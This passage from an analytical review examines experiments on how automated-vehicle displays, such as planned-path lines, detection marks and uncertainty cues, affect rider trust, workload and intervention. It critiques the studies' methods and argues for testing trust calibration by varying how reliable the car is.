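Riders with sounds reported significantly more comfort (p = 0.004), trust (p = 0.002) and safety (p = 0.0005) than riders with pictures alone, although Basantis and colleagues had expected sounds alone to score lowest. The pictures-only group gave the lowest average ratings on all three measures, below even the group with no display.

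The riders' comments suggest why. Most of those who had a screen noticed that the car was not staying in the center of its lane. They could compare the neat path on the screen with the real road, which made the car look worse. In the simulator study of the center screen, the car followed a perfect route, so the display showed no such errors.

Riders rated the sounds better than the pictures at communicating the car's planned path (p = 0.04), although no tone indicated a turn. Basantis and colleagues think that riders who liked the sounds rated them highly on everything. If so, ratings of how clearly a display shows the path partly measure how much people like the display.

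A brief explanation may also have affected comfort. The researchers told an early no-display group that the car would not follow the lane lines precisely, that the steering wheel made noise, and that they were on a closed test track. These riders gave such high ratings that the researchers worried the displays could not improve on them, so they ran a second no-display group without the explanation and used it as the comparison.

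The p-values probably make these results look more certain than they are. The 37 participants were spread over these groups, which averaged only seven or eight people each. Each person answered after several rides, and the researchers counted answers rather than people in their charts. If they did the same in their statistical tests, they treated several answers from one person as independent evidence.

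On the last ride, the car failed to show the inflatable pedestrian and ran it over. Only one of the 37 riders pressed the stop button, and that rider had the version with sounds. Among the 17 riders whose faces were captured on usable video, five of the six with pictures alone showed no reaction in the 20 seconds before the impact, compared with three of the five with no display. Several riders with screens looked at them for most of that time.

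Some riders thought the button was for emergencies inside the car, such as illness, so the result is partly due to poor instructions. Still, the pictures-only group trusted the car least and hardly reacted to its worst failure, so lower trust evidently did not make these riders watch the road.

### Detection, prediction and the planned path

Several research groups have studied which displayed information changes trust. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) had 216 people in the United States watch a video of a drive through the busy center of Ulm, Germany, and imagine they were riding in an automated car. The researchers drew marks on the video to imitate an augmented-reality display covering the windshield.

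They tested three kinds of marks in every combination, including none:

- Detection: colored shapes over pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs.
- Prediction: symbols showing whether pedestrians meant to cross, and arrows showing where other vehicles would go.
- Planned path: arrows in front of the car, changing from blue to pink as the path became less certain.

Viewers who saw the planned path trusted the car less, with an average rating of 3.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.54 for those who did not see it (p = 0.001). The difference is moderate, at about 0.43 standard deviations. No two of the eight combinations differed significantly in trust after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result depends on pooling all the viewers who saw a path.

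Showing predictions raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale and made the view seem more cluttered. Showing the planned path had no significant effect on workload. Neither of these displays, nor showing detected objects, changed viewers' ratings of their own overall situation awareness. Showing detected objects improved viewers' understanding of the situation only when the planned path was also visible.

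The drive was identical in every version, but viewers who saw the planned path thought the car was worse at recognizing signs and at predicting what pedestrians and vehicles would do. Colley and colleagues conclude that people initially trust automated cars too much, and that the marks lower trust to a better level by revealing the software's imperfections.

That interpretation is possible, but the experiment could not test it. The detection marks and pedestrian symbols came from real software, including its errors, but the researchers drew the car's path by hand in a video editor. Lower trust could mean that viewers had learned something true about automated cars or that they disliked the arrows.

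*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result. In the first of its two experiments, 280 people watched a simulated city drive, again with the marks on a simulated windshield. The experiment compared twelve ways of drawing the future paths of the car and other vehicles against drawing no paths. The paths appeared as a single line, two lines at the car's edges or a widening cone, and some changed color or faded with distance to show that the software was less certain.

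None of the drawings significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload compared with no drawing. Viewers understood the situation better with the single line than with the double line. One participant thought other people could mistake the double line for headlights. Fading made understanding worse. According to the abstract, color conveys uncertainty best, but no drawing was clearly best in the experiment, and the researchers chose a colored line for the second experiment partly because earlier work had used one.

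In the second experiment, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real driving. This time the paths came from working software, which planned the car's route and predicted other vehicles' movements over the next three seconds. Colley and colleagues report that showing the planned path increased trust, and that showing other vehicles' predicted paths increased perceived safety.

Even here, a person drove while the cameras recorded, and the researchers calculated the planned path afterwards. Viewers therefore saw a plan that had not steered the car, though it was usually close enough to the driver's route to look convincing.

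A hand-drawn path lowered trust in 2022, and a path from real planning software raised it in 2023. The difference may come from the software, the simpler line, the longer video, or the explanation of the colors that viewers got beforehand. The effects are small, so chance could also have contributed. The first 2023 experiment found no change, so showing a planned path doesn't affect trust consistently.

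All three experiments imitated head-up displays, with the marks in their true positions on the road, an advantage an instrument cluster would lack. The 2023 paper cites an earlier virtual-reality study in which showing pedestrians' intentions on the windshield required less mental effort and produced more trust than showing them on a tablet in the center console. It also cites Kunze and colleagues, who argued against showing uncertainty on the instrument cluster because it could add to drivers' workload, and used a light strip and a vibrating seat instead.

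### A display tuned for high ratings

If people want different displays, a program could adjust the display to each person. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this over three days with 74 people, who used a simulation on their own computers. The display was again a simulated augmented-reality windshield, with 16 settings that included whether to show the planned path and how wide and transparent to make it.

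On the first day, some participants rode the same 33-second route 10 or 15 times and rated the display after each ride. A program used the ratings to choose the next design, to find one that scored well on trust, perceived safety, mental workload and several other measures at once. Other participants designed their own display or used one that experts had designed, and one group had no display. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone with a display either to keep the first day's design or to have the program keep adjusting it.

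| Average rating with continued adjustment | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People whose display design kept changing trusted the car significantly more than people whose design stayed fixed. The test statistics correspond to a partial eta squared of about 0.26 for trust and 0.17 for workload, both large effects. Workload and perceived safety improved mostly between the first and second days, which suggests that some of the improvement came from participants getting used to the simulation.

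The effect on trust is less certain than its size suggests. If continued adjustment caused the difference between the groups, that difference should have grown over the three days, but it did not grow significantly. Colley and colleagues describe the groups as close on the first day, but part of the difference may have existed by then. Ratings of usefulness, workload and perceived safety did diverge significantly over the three days.

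The planned path was only one of many settings, so the results can't show what it contributed. The experiment is more important as a warning about method, because the program searched for designs that people trusted without any data on whether the car was trustworthy. The simulated car followed a predetermined route, so nobody could trust it too much. On a real road, the same program would favor a bold, steady line over a flickering one, even if the flicker was the only sign that the software's lane estimate was uncertain.

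### Ratings from real vehicles

The runway and the Virginia Tech roads were closed to other traffic. Rittger and colleagues tested their head-down display on public roads, but they compared two ways of drawing a bend, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether passengers would rather see a planned path or nothing.

The 2026 paper by Colley and colleagues cites real-vehicle studies of planned-path displays by Flohr and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. According to the paper, these studies confirmed that showing detected objects and the planned path is important for keeping trust at an appropriate level and makes displays more useful and pleasant. The paper gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or display positions for these studies, so its summary does not show how large the benefit was or whether it would apply to an instrument cluster.

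The paper also reports that earlier work by some of the same researchers found higher trust with the planned path and higher workload with other road users' predicted paths. The 2022 experiment did find higher workload with the predicted paths, but it found lower trust with the planned path, so the paper's summary makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

Simulators and online videos could bias ratings in either direction. People who know they can't crash have less fear for a display to relieve, so the benefit on a real road might be larger. But real cars wander, brake a little late and change their plans, and showing those flaws could lower ratings, as it did in Virginia.

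### Whether the car deserves the trust

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the car is better than the driver had thought. Suppose drivers rate their trust in two cars from 0 to 100, where one car drives well and the other often plans a bad path. The numbers below are invented to show the difference between raising trust and calibrating it.

| | Trust in the reliable car | Trust in the faulty car | Difference |
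|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Display A | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Display B | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Display A improves trust calibration because drivers can tell the reliable car from the less reliable one. Display B raises trust in both cars by about the same amount. An experiment that used only the reliable car would make Display B look like the better choice.

The argument that a planned path works like Display A starts with the driver being able to check it. The screen shows a new prediction every few seconds, and the driver soon sees whether it was right. After watching the car follow many sensible paths, a driver has good reason to trust the next one, but a path that cuts a corner is a good reason to keep both hands on the wheel. Without the path, the driver learns only from what the car does, and may never find out that it planned a bad maneuver and then changed the plan.

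The Virginia Tech riders trusted the car less when the screen showed it was off-center. The 2023 paper by Colley and colleagues also summarizes an experiment in which Helldin and colleagues showed drivers bars indicating how certain the automation was. Those drivers trusted the car less and took over sooner.

The opposing argument is that people don't check whether the planned path is right. A smooth, bright line makes the software look competent, and a driver who is inclined to relax may take the line as proof. It looks just as convincing when the planner is wrong. The riders who rated tones as a good guide to the planned path seem to have judged the display by how much they liked it, and drivers could judge the car the same way.

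Drivers can also keep trusting a car after a failure that ought to reduce their trust. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw the planned path reported more trust right after the car missed a hazard than drivers who did not see it. The 2023 paper cites a similar finding by Kraus and colleagues, that users' trust can hold steady after a malfunction if the system explains its behavior well. Keeping that trust would be reasonable if the explanation showed that the fault was rare and harmless, but dangerous if the fault was likely to recur.

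The case for Display B also has a weakness. Confident drawings do not always raise trust. They lowered it in the 2022 experiment and did not increase it in the first 2023 experiment, so drawings evidently vary in how persuasive they are.

To choose between the two arguments, researchers have to vary how reliable the car is, and most did not. The car made no mistakes in the center-screen experiment or the three-day study. In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, viewers saw the same drive whatever the display. All the Virginia Tech riders met the same failure, and the researchers left the ratings from that ride out of their main analysis. Wang and colleagues' drivers all met the same six silent failures, and there was no comparison group whose car detected every hazard. The Australian photo experiment showed people both safe and unsafe paths, but every group saw a path, so it could not measure how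 seeing one affected trust.

Two older experiments on uncertainty come closer, because the display changed with the automation's confidence during the drive. Helldin and colleagues used the bars, and Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol that appeared when the automation reached its limits. Both were dashboard symbols, according to the 2026 paper. Beller's drivers had more time to collision left when they took over and trusted the car more, whereas Helldin's drivers took over sooner and trusted it less. Drivers responded better in both experiments while trust moved in opposite directions, so an average trust rating can't show whether a display helped. Neither display showed a planned path, and both depended on the car detecting its own uncertainty, which it does not do in a silent failure.

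A direct test on a cluster would need four groups of supervising drivers, one for each combination of reliable or faulty car and planned path shown or hidden. If the path raised trust in the reliable car by 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the 2022 effect, and lowered it equally in the faulty car, the test would need roughly 50 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that the path's effect differs between the cars. The faulty car would have to make errors that the path can show, such as heading for the wrong lane.

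The researchers would also have to count interventions in both cars. A display that calibrates trust should increase interventions in the faulty car but not in the reliable one. Trust ratings alone would not be enough, because people can distrust a car and still watch it run over a pedestrian without intervening, as most of the riders in Virginia did.
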